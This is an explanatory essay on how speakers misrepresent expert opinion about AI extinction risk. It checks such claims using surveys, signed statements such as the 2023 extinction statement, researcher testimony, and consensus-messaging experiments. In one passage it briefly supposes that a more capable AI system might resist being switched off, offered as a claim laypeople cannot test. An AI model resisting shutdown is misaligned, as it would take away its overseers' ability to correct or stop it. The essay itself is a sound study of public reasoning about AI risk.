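# Misrepresenting expert opinion on AI extinction risk, and how to check it

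## Why a false report of expert opinion counts against a speaker's honesty

Researchers, company executives, journalists and campaigners disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and many of them support their position by reporting what experts think. Some say that most AI researchers fear a catastrophe, while others say that hardly any serious researcher does. These claims are about what researchers believe, so they can be false even when the speaker is right about AI itself. Speakers usually rely on a handful of surveys of AI researchers and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023.

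The people making these claims fall roughly into two camps, both of which include experts. The concerned camp holds that the risk of extinction from AI deserves serious attention. The sceptical camp holds that others exaggerate the risk, or that talking about it distracts from more pressing problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, sets out to explain a "massive divergence" in their views ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe). It also warns that misplaced doubt could be catastrophic, and that undue alarm could lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities. Because experts are so divided, each camp can quote real experts and real estimates, and may be tempted to present them as if no experts disagreed.

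### Judging whom to believe

Most people who hear these claims can't assess the technical arguments. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the University of Michigan philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that laypeople mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. She has in mind someone with a high-school education who can use a search engine. That person can ask whether a speaker deserves trust, and whether the people who deserve trust agree with each other.

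Anderson says that judging a speaker's trustworthiness takes three assessments. To assess expertise, listeners consider whether the speaker has access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. Anderson ranks speakers from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. To assess honesty, listeners consider whether the speaker is disposed to communicate what he or she believes. Anderson's standard of honesty rules out lying, and also misleading people by reporting only selected beliefs or beliefs they will probably misread without further explanation.

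Epistemic responsibility means responding to the evidence and objections that other inquirers raise. Anderson gives an imaginary example of someone failing to do this. A man who rejects evolution says that no transitional fossils exist, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Even an onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't addressed the evidence.

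For honesty, Anderson lists four things that count against a speaker:

- conflicts of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim;
- past scientific dishonesty, which includes plagiarism, faked data and repeatedly citing research that does not support one's claims;
- misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data, other misleading uses of statistics, or quotations out of context;
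- persistently misrepresenting what opponents argue or claim, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

These are honesty markers, signs a layperson can see that raise or lower trust in a speaker's honesty. Anderson wrote about people who testify on scientific questions, but the markers also apply fairly well to advocates and journalists. A distinguished AI researcher who reports what colleagues think is doing a pollster's job, and expertise in machine learning gives no special authority on poll results.

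False claims of consensus do not have their own entry on the list, which Anderson says is not exhaustive. Knowing what a consensus is and what would count as evidence of one helps show where they belong.

### What a consensus is, and how climate science shows one

Anderson says that a robust scientific consensus exists when the vast majority of diverse inquirers converge on certain conclusions. Diversity matters because researchers with different training, evidence and methods catch each other's biases. She also requires experts to be trustworthy, so a consensus is the agreement of the vast majority of a field's diverse, trustworthy experts on a stated proposition. Stating the proposition matters for AI because researchers could agree almost unanimously that the risk of extinction is above zero while disagreeing widely over whether it is 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. Anderson gives no number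 for "vast majority", so borderline cases will stay arguable, but a 55–45 split is plainly not a consensus.

Her advice to laypeople depends on whether one exists. Before a consensus, they should suspend judgment. After it, they should accept what the experts have concluded, even if a few scientists dissent or a few members of the majority turn out to have made mistakes. (Suspending judgment about extinction is not the same as assuming that the risk is nil. A real split among experts is itself a reason not to be confident either way.)

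Laypeople can use three sources of evidence to find out which situation they are in. They can read reviews of the peer-reviewed literature to see whether most work in the field supports the same opinion. They can look at surveys of experts, checking whether the questions favoured one answer and whether the experts sampled were trustworthy and representative. And they can read consensus statements and reports from leaders in the field, such as those of national academies of science.

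Anderson tried this on climate change in 2010, starting from a web search and Wikipedia, and all three sources supported the same conclusion. A 2004 literature review found that 75 per cent of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, none rejected it, and 25 per cent took no position on recent climate change. One survey found that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Another study, which compiled a database of well-published climate researchers, put the figure at 97 to 98 per cent. Statements from 32 national science academies had also endorsed the theory of human-caused warming.

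A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argues that AI risk isn't a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the relevant experts are. The commenter thinks that technical researchers may be the best available choice, but that their job is to make local progress, and forecasting the global effects of that progress is a different skill. A forum comment carries little authority, but the point seems right, and it applies to every survey of AI researchers.

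In a note, Anderson responds to another philosopher, Michael Fuerstein, who had objected that not every subject is as clear-cut as global warming. Fuerstein's example was supply-side economics, where a web search produces jargon and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that economists do agree that tax cuts at current American rates do not pay for themselves, and that knowledgeable citizens had failed to inform the public. That reply works only where experts agree. On AI extinction risk, the honest report may be that experts disagree, and by how much.

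### Four ways to misreport experts

The simplest misreport is to claim that experts agree when they are split. A listener who ought to suspend judgment then accepts a conclusion instead. Either camp can do this. "AI scientists agree that this technology could kill us all" and "AI scientists agree that this is science fiction" are both false if the scientists disagree.

Denying a consensus has the opposite effect, persuading people to suspend judgment when they have good grounds for accepting a conclusion. In the climate dispute, the Oregon Petition, a list of people who rejected the consensus on warming, had a claimed 31,072 signers as of 2008. Anderson points out that only 3,697 of them claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and only 1,400 a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate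 science and found one active researcher among them, and six who said they would not sign again. A report by minority staff of a US Senate committee listed more than 700 people as dissenting scientists. Many were not scientists, and many others accepted the consensus and had protested, without success, against being included.

A speaker can also hide disagreement among experts without saying anything false. They might name three eminent researchers who fear extinction and omit equally eminent ones who don't, or quote only the percentage of survey respondents on one side. Anderson's climate case contains no example of this, presumably because climate scientists disagreed so little. Hiding disagreement would still violate her definition of honesty, which rules out misleading people through selective reporting.

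A bad television debate presents a fringe view as half the field by inviting one guest for and one against. Anderson cites a content analysis in which nearly 60 per cent of climate articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about the existence or causes of climate change, compared with 9 per cent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. The American journalists may well have meant to be fair. Some researchers blame a professional norm of "balance", under which journalists set a contrary opinion, however weakly supported, beside each scientific conclusion.

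Denial and false balance are possible only where there is a real consensus. If experts are as divided over AI extinction risk as they appear to be, the errors to expect are mostly invented consensus and hidden disagreement, from both camps. A sceptic who describes a sizeable worried minority as a few cranks makes much the same error as a concerned speaker who leaves out the experts who aren't worried.

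Most of these errors fit markers that Anderson already lists. A speaker who claims that a survey found a consensus when it didn't is using statistics misleadingly, and one who keeps citing that survey also fits her item about research that does not support one's claims. A speaker who tells an audience that nobody serious disagrees is misrepresenting opponents, some of whom are serious. The bare assertion that "most experts think so", with no figure and no named opponent, fits least well. Counting it against a speaker's honesty relies on Anderson's list being open-ended and on her broader idea of honesty.

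### Median, mean and share

Knowing three terms makes it easier to spot misleading uses of statistics. Suppose five researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84 per cent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5 per cent. The mean is the ordinary average, here the total of 100 divided by five, or 20 per cent. A share is the percentage of respondents whose answer reaches a given level. Two of the five said 10 per cent or more, so the share at that level is 40 per cent.

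All three numbers are correct, but they leave different impressions. The mean is four times the median because one researcher gave a very high answer. A concerned speaker will prefer to quote the mean and a sceptical one the median, and neither misleads anybody as long as they say which figure they are quoting. But a speaker who says "most researchers see a 20 per cent chance of extinction" has turned a true mean into a false claim about a majority, because only one of the five gave an answer that high.

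### Whether such reports change what people believe

A layperson who hears a false claim about AI can check it against what experts think. A false claim about what experts think makes that check less reliable. It also gives the speaker other people's authority, since the listener treats one person's word as the word of thousands. These are reasons to think such errors do special harm. How much they shift public belief has to be tested by experiment, and the answer is less clear-cut than this argument suggests.

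Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested 696 psychology students in New Zealand. One group read a sentence saying that, in a recent survey, 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. A second group read the same sentence with the figure changed to 63 per cent, and a control group read neither. The first group's average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 79 to 92 per cent, while the second group's fell from 79 to 67. Yet all three groups ended up with practically identical beliefs about climate change itself.

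Two more groups read about genetically modified food, in a test that comes close to measuring the effect of an invented consensus. One message said that 97 per cent of food scientists agree such food is safe to eat. Kerr and Wilson chose the number to match the climate message. They acknowledge that it is unlikely to reflect the real level of agreement, which nobody had measured, though they do think a reasonably strong consensus on safety exists. The made-up figure raised the students' estimate of agreement by 30 points, from 57 to 87 per cent. Their own belief that the food is safe averaged 4.37 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a point higher than the control group's 4.02.

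Belief may have shifted for food but not for climate because the students already accepted climate change and had little room to shift further. If so, public views on AI extinction risk might behave more like views on modified food, but this is a guess that these experiments did not test. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* comes closest to testing it. In two experiments, consensus messages strengthened people's sense that scientists agree, which in turn raised support for AI research. However, the subject was beneficial AI, not extinction risk.

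Researchers dispute the "gateway belief model", the idea that perceived agreement opens the way to other beliefs. Sander van der Linden and colleagues claimed support for it in 2015 with an experiment on 1,104 people. Ten groups read some version of the 97 per cent message about climate scientists, and a control group read unrelated news. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data by comparing people who saw the message with those who didn't, a comparison the original paper had reported only for perceived agreement. The two groups differed by 12.8 points on perceived agreement, but both had a median of 86 on a 0 to 100 scale of belief that climate change is happening. Median support for action was 80 in one group and 82 in the other, and the means differed by 2.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce.

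Van der Linden's team rejected this, arguing that the analysis should compare how much each person changed, that a message can work through perceived agreement even when a direct comparison shows no effect, and that their own larger replication had found direct effects on all the main measures. Kerr and Wilson also followed newer statistical guidance that allows for such indirect effects, and found one for the 97 per cent climate message.

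The best evidence comes from a much bigger experiment on 10,527 people, which Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They registered their hypotheses in advance and measured effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The 97 per cent message raised perceived agreement by 0.47. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message perceived more agreement than about 68 per cent of the control group. The effects on belief that climate change is real and that humans cause it were only 0.06 and 0.10, which puts the average reader above 52 to 54 per cent of the control group. Support for public action barely changed. The volunteers were not representative of their countries, but earlier analyses that pooled many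 studies had found effects of about the same size.

So one message reliably changes what people think experts believe, but changes their own views only a little. Repeated messages might have a larger effect, which a single-message experiment can't show. The case for counting a false report of expert opinion against the speaker is therefore stronger if it rests on how the report distorts the listener's evidence, and how easily someone can discover that it's false, than if it rests on the report's power to persuade.

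### Why a layperson can check

A layperson has no good way to test the claim that an AI system more capable than people would resist being switched off. The claim that most AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction sounds just as technical, but it is about answers to a survey, and the results are published in a table. A layperson can check it by finding the table and comparing it with what the speaker said. This takes patience and an understanding of the three statistical terms above, but no knowledge of how an AI system works.

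Anderson asks only that the information appear in the first few results of a simple search, or behind a prominent link from one of them. That is optimistic for AI, where the number a speaker quotes may be deep inside a long report, but the documents exist and many are free to read. The mistake reflects on the speaker because the speaker could have checked them too. Experts often get hard technical questions wrong in good faith. But misstating a published percentage to an audience suggests at least a lack of care, though one wrong number is not enough to show an intention to deceive.

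Readers are also likely to apply the test unevenly. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called it a low risk, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Someone who already leans towards one camp on AI will probably check the other camp's numbers first, so it helps to check a few from their own camp too.

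None of this works on a claim too vague to be proved wrong. "Experts are worried about AI" doesn't specify which experts or what worries them, so no survey results could contradict it.

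## Restating a "most experts think" claim so that it can be checked

Readers can often turn a claim as loose as "experts are worried about AI" into one that a survey could contradict. The way to do it is to rewrite the claim with five parts filled in:

- which experts the speaker means
- which proposition those experts believe
- what quantity, meaning either how many of them believe it or how probable they think it is
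- what date the claim describes
- what source the speaker has for it

It's best to start from the speaker's own words, because journalists and opponents often change one of the claim's parts when they paraphrase it. If the speaker left a part out, the rewritten claim should leave it blank, because a reader who fills it in with a guess may be checking a claim the speaker didn't mean.

"Experts fear that AI could kill everyone" sounds like one claim, but a speaker could mean either option in each row below.

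| Part | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which experts | Authors at leading AI conferences | Safety staff at three companies |
| Which proposition | AI will probably cause human extinction | Nobody can rule extinction out |
| What quantity | More than half of them | A few dozen of them |
| What date | This year | 2016 |
| What source | An anonymous survey with published results | Conversations the speaker had at work |

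That makes 32 different claims from one sentence, and some could be true while others are false.

A change of proposition is probably the hardest misrepresentation to notice. MIT Technology Review (2016) published an article whose headline denied that experts see superintelligent AI (AI more capable than people) as a threat to humanity. But the author argued that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon, and listed its potential risk among the "valid concerns about AI". Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away may still think it would be dangerous.

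The word "doom" causes the same trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI at Meta, had called doom narratives wrong and "extremely destructive". Those narratives were mainly about mass job loss. When LeCun used the word in 2023, journalists took him to mean extinction.

The share of researchers who hold a view is easy to confuse with the probability they give to an outcome, because both can be percentages. Among 1,000 researchers, "10 per cent think AI will cause extinction" could mean that 100 are convinced and 900 are not worried at all. "Researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction" could mean that all 1,000 give that same estimate. A speaker who shortens either claim to "10 per cent" leaves out which of the two is meant.

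### Four verdicts

After filling in the parts, the reader looks for data on the same people, proposition and date. The claim is *supported* if the data match it and *contradicted* if they conflict with it. It is *unsupported* if it is specific enough to test but neither the speaker nor anyone else seems to have the data. It is *too vague to test* if no data could settle it.

You can tell an unsupported claim from a vague one by imagining that you could ask every expert in the world one question and get honest answers. If it's clear what to ask and which answers would prove the speaker wrong, the claim is only unsupported; otherwise it is too vague. A sentence often has several readings, and it's fairer to judge each one separately.

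An unsupported claim can still be true. Kerr and Wilson gave students a made-up figure about food scientists, but a large majority of food scientists may still have thought modified food safe. Missing data count against a claim only if they should be there, as when a speaker says that a particular survey found something and the published results contain nothing of the kind. If nobody has ever polled the people in question, the lack of a poll is not evidence of what they think.

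### LeCun on face-palming researchers

On 4 May 2023 LeCun tweeted that AI researchers' "most common reaction" to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". Silicon UK embedded the whole tweet, which begins "This is absolutely correct" and links to another post. "These prophecies" presumably refers to the subject of that post, which Silicon UK doesn't explain.

The date matters too, because LeCun posted the tweet 26 days before the statement on extinction risk came out on 30 May 2023 (Goudarzi, 2023). Silicon UK and the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* both quoted the tweet when covering the statement, so readers could easily think LeCun was describing how researchers had reacted to it. Researchers may have face-palmed at the statement as well, but the tweet is not evidence that they did.

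LeCun's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the most common reaction need not be a majority reaction. If 30 per cent of researchers face-palmed, 25 per cent worried, 25 per cent shrugged and 20 per cent had never heard the prophecies, LeCun would be right even though 70 per cent did not face-palm.

The proposition also needs restating, because face-palming expresses exasperation, which is compatible with many estimates of the risk. A researcher might groan at a forecast of certain doom by 2030 and still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at leading AI venues, polled them later in 2023, but it asked for probabilities rather than reactions. Its results can test the claim that most AI researchers consider the risk negligible. Many readers would accept that claim as a paraphrase of LeCun, but he did not write it in that tweet.

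To test what LeCun did write, someone would have needed to show a random sample of AI researchers the original post in May 2023 and ask for their reactions. No such poll seems to exist, and LeCun cited none. His claim is almost too vague to test as posted. It becomes testable if the missing post is supplied and "face palming" is read as "dismissing it as silly", but it is still unsupported.

The BBC added its own claim that "many other experts similarly believe" fears of AI wiping out humanity are unrealistic and a distraction, but gave no count. It quoted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who holds this view, and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that she worried more about risks closer to the present. Someone with Renieris's priorities could still take extinction seriously. "Many" is true if a few hundred researchers agree with Narayanan,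 which seems likely, but they could be a majority of the field or a twentieth of it.

In May 2026, LeCun said there was a long history of AI researchers having "a widely optimistic view" of when machines will become more intelligent than humans, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). His claim is about the timing predicted by several generations of researchers, but he gave no quantity and no source. If he meant that some researchers in each period expected such machines too soon, a handful of failed forecasts would support him. Evidence that typical researchers did so would have to include forecasts from people who seldom make them in public, because confident forecasters attract the most attention. Axios quoted no such evidence, so the claim about typical researchers is unsupported.

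Neither reading is about extinction, though a listener could easily take the remark as another expert dismissing the risk. The remark is also slightly at odds with the tweet. In 2023 LeCun cited AI researchers' reactions in his favour, but in 2026 he warned that AI researchers have a poor record. He could be right both times, since the subjects differ, but a listener should want to know why the field's opinion counts on one question and not on the other.

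### Coxon on the people building AI

The concerned camp's most widely read recent claim came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On X he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. The *Hindustan Times* headlined its story *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, and later in the headline attributed to him the claim that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade. He may well think so, but the headline omits "the people building AI earnestly believe", which turns a claim about expert opinion into a claim about AI.

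Filling in the five parts takes some work. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon as writing in the same thread that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so "the people building AI" can hardly mean everyone at the leading companies. The proposition concerns future systems and has a deadline of around 2030. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He gave neither kind of quantity, and "could" covers a chance of one in a thousand as well as one in two. His source was what colleagues had told him. He added that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private.

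He also told WIRED that "the consensus" is that the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting colleagues at Anthropic. That is a consensus among people he knew at one company about when the important decisions will come. Repeating it as "the consensus among AI researchers is that we have two years left" would change both who holds the view and what the view is.

Current and former laboratory staff backed him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Many readers will have taken these as confirmation of his exact words, but they differ from his claim and from each other:

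- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent "within the next decade". That runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's deadline.
- Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and used to work at Google DeepMind, called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She was replying to Coxon's opening post, in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and not to the sentence about what AI builders believe.
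- Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He gave no date.
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were on literal extinction, though he saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity.

News of further support again made the claim less clear. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Losing control of AI might lead to extinction, but a person can think loss of control is fairly likely and extinction much less likely.

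Qureshi had earlier described the same circles more cautiously. In a July 2026 introduction to a podcast with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who had interviewed people in Silicon Valley off the record, Qureshi wrote that many AI researchers expect mass job displacement and that "some" think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone. "Some" and "the people building AI" could describe the same group of worried staff, and only a count would show which phrase is fairer.

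A good test of Coxon's claim would be an anonymous poll asking a random sample of technical staff at the leading companies how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. The pollster would have to decide in advance what probability counts as believing that it "could" happen, say 1 per cent. If most staff gave a lower probability, Coxon would be wrong, at least on that reading of "could".

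No poll of this kind seems to have been published. Surveys of AI researchers usually recruit people who have published papers, so they probably under-represent laboratory staff, many of whom publish little. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median answer for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 10 per cent, but that survey covered a different population and its question did not include Coxon's deadline.

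Whether Coxon's claim is supported depends on how many of the people building AI he meant. Some of them have said publicly that they believe it could kill everyone, which supports the claim if he meant only some. If he meant nearly all of them, the claim is hard to reconcile with his own remark about OpenAI. Most readers probably understood him to mean most of them, and that claim is unsupported.

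### The Palisade interviews

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half, the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, gave no number but said nobody knew whether we would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead".

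These people come from the population Coxon was describing, so the interviews are more relevant to his claim than a survey of university researchers would be. But Palisade acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. According to SMARTmania's summary of Palisade's notes, Palisade approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Only one of the 12 interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon.

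Nearly all of this makes it more likely that the interviewer finds worried people. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 think the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent. An interviewer with the right contacts could fill all 22 interviews from those 50. The videos would look the same if 900 researchers were worried. More interviews found in the same way would add vivid detail but would not show what share of the researchers are worried.

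The interviews are much better evidence against claims that *nobody* holds a view. If Nanda is sincere, his example is enough to refute "no one who works on this stuff believes it". Several participants said that their concern about existential risk was sincere and not marketing. People would say the same if it were marketing, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

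### What testimony about colleagues is worth

Coxon and LeCun were both reporting what their colleagues think. Anyone in that position has a lopsided view, because people tend to confide in those they expect to agree with them, and a frightened conversation over lunch is easier to remember than an hour of debugging. People also interpret what they hear, so "I'm scared about where this is going" can become "believes it could kill us all" without anybody lying. Outsiders can't check private conversations.

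Still, someone who has worked in a laboratory for years knows more about the mood there than an outsider does, so their testimony can be evidence, even if it is weak. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that most laboratory researchers share Coxon's belief and that only a few do. The chance that someone would resign and post as he did might be 90 per cent if most share it, and 60 per cent if only a few do, since these companies are large and one alarmed employee is enough. After seeing the post, the reader should raise the probability that most share the belief from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks such a post about equally likely in both cases should barely change their estimate.

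The replies Coxon received from staff are limited evidence of what most experts think, because the staff chose to reply and Zeteo chose to feature people who were sounding the alarm. Employee letters have a similar limitation, because their signers chose to sign.

A witness's incentives also matter. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his shares vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value, though four months is a short time to learn what colleagues privately believe. LeCun had longer and wider experience of the field when he posted his tweet, but he worked for Meta, which had an interest in people not fearing AI. Neither man's position shows that he was wrong or insincere.

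LeCun's and Coxon's claims could both have been accurate. In May 2023, LeCun described how AI researchers in general reacted to certain prophecies. More than three years later, Coxon described what staff at frontier laboratories (the companies building the most advanced models) think could happen. Using one claim to refute the other would require evidence that the two groups think alike and that opinion hadn't changed in between.

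Both men have also suggested that public statements give a false picture of what experts think. Coxon said that senior people hide their fear from the press. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, LeCun posted on Facebook in October 2023 asking experts who don't believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, which suggests he thought many were keeping quiet. An anonymous poll could settle whether either was right, but counting public statements can't, because the disagreement is about people who haven't made any.

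A poll of laboratory staff looks feasible. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has set up an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, with controlled entry points to check that respondents work there. AIWI says it wants to understand how staff raise concerns and how the companies manage risk, so the survey may provide little evidence of how likely staff think extinction is. AIWI also promises not to compare companies, so the results won't show whether Coxon was right about the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

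## Checking claims that rest on the 2023 statement and other signed letters

Until someone polls staff at AI labs, people who want to show that experts are worried will mostly cite signatures, especially those on the 2023 statement. The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

The Center for AI Safety says on the page hosting its *Statement on AI Risk* that it kept the text short because people find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. It hoped a short statement would make this easier and open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures take those risks seriously, so that worried people would know about each other.

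A short text also gives signers less to disagree with. The sentence leaves out four things that people often attribute to those who signed it:

- **Probability.** Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sign, and so can someone who puts it at 50 per cent. A person can call nuclear war a global priority without expecting one.
- **Date.** A signer may be thinking of 2030 or of the next century.
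- **Mechanism.** People might lose control of an AI system, or use one to build a weapon that kills everyone. The sentence covers both.
- **Policy.** A signer may want a ban on more powerful systems, or only more money for safety research.

A speaker who says that the signers "expect AI to wipe us out within a decade" has added a probability and a date to what they signed. Some signers may well expect that, but evidence for it has to come from something else they wrote.

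### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had verified signers through email confirmation or personal contact. By 2024 its online sign-up form asked for a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and included a checkbox marked "I am an AI scientist".

The published list divides people into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". If the Center relied on the tick box, some signers chose their own label. The labels are a little inconsistent: a director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an AI scientist, while Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, is listed among the other notable figures. They are good enough for a rough count, but not for an argument that would change if the count were off by ten names.

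The copy of the Center for AI Safety list archived on 31 May 2023, the day after publication, has about 376 names, about 160 of them labeled as AI scientists. By October 2024 the list had grown to about 690 names, including about 310 AI scientists. AI scientists made up a little under half of the signers on both dates.

The signatories of the 2023 statement include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award and are the two most cited computer scientists, according to the press release. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories include philosophers, physicists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the same release, and Yann LeCun's name is not on the list.

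Several people who spoke up in 2026 had also signed the 2023 statement. They include Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and at least four of Palisade's interviewees: Neel Nanda, Geoffrey Irving, Mary Phuong and Jeffrey Ladish. Anyone who cites the 2023 signatures and the Palisade interviews as two separate groups of worried experts counts those four twice.

### The missing denominator

Signatures, like the Palisade interviews, can refute a claim that *nobody* holds a view, such as "no serious AI researcher worries about extinction". Nanda and Hubinger have since backed up their signatures with their own estimates.

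Signatures are poor evidence for "most AI researchers are worried about extinction", because a list of signatures gives the number who agree but not the size of the whole group, and working out a share takes both. If the Center had asked 200 AI scientists to sign and 160 did, 80 per cent of those it asked would have agreed. If it had asked 20,000, the same 160 would be 0.8 per cent. Neither the press release nor the statement's page gives the number of people invited.

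Knowing that number would help less than it seems, because people have different reasons for not signing. Some disagree. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher who isn't on the list, wrote in *Existential Risk* that he was glad to see others offer an alternative to the story of AI as an extinction risk. He added that he had high regard for some of the people who do see such a risk and was arranging to talk to a few of them. Others may agree with every word but avoid group statements or work for an employer who would object, and many were probably never asked.

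Sceptics can misuse the missing denominator too. University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in 2024, so the 310 AI scientists on the longer list are at most about 7 per cent of the field. This doesn't show that the other 93 per cent refused to sign, since most of them probably never had to decide.

The 2023 statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, and its signers spoke only for themselves. It somewhat resembles the consensus statements that Anderson accepts as evidence, but national academies of science can claim to represent a profession and the Center cannot.

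### What a signature reveals about the signer

At least one signer of the 2023 statement did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, which he published two days after the statement came out. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list in October 2024.

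Journalists who read his signature as a warning about extinction were reasonable, given the text he had signed, but they were wrong about him. Nobody seems to have polled the other signers, so it is unknown how many are like him.

Critics of the statement have guessed at what its signatories believe. Schneier quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a significant scientific advance. Schneier agreed. Their claim about expert opinion is unsupported, since the quoted passage gives no count of signatories who hold this view, but Lazar and his co-authors did present it as their opinion rather than a finding.

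The best evidence on why people sign such statements comes from a study of a different letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, examined what the early signers had meant by it. They emailed 143 signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

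Almost none of the signers had much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

They signed anyway because they thought AI development was going too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs or a few companies gaining too much power. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average this one matched his views.

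A few signatories were very worried about extinction. James Koppel argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind. Somebody who accepts that argument could demand drastic action while thinking extinction very unlikely, so a signature alone doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a course at MIT, and it has not been peer reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and those who did may have had more reservations to explain than those who didn't. Struckman and Kupiec also give no exact count for their "large majority".

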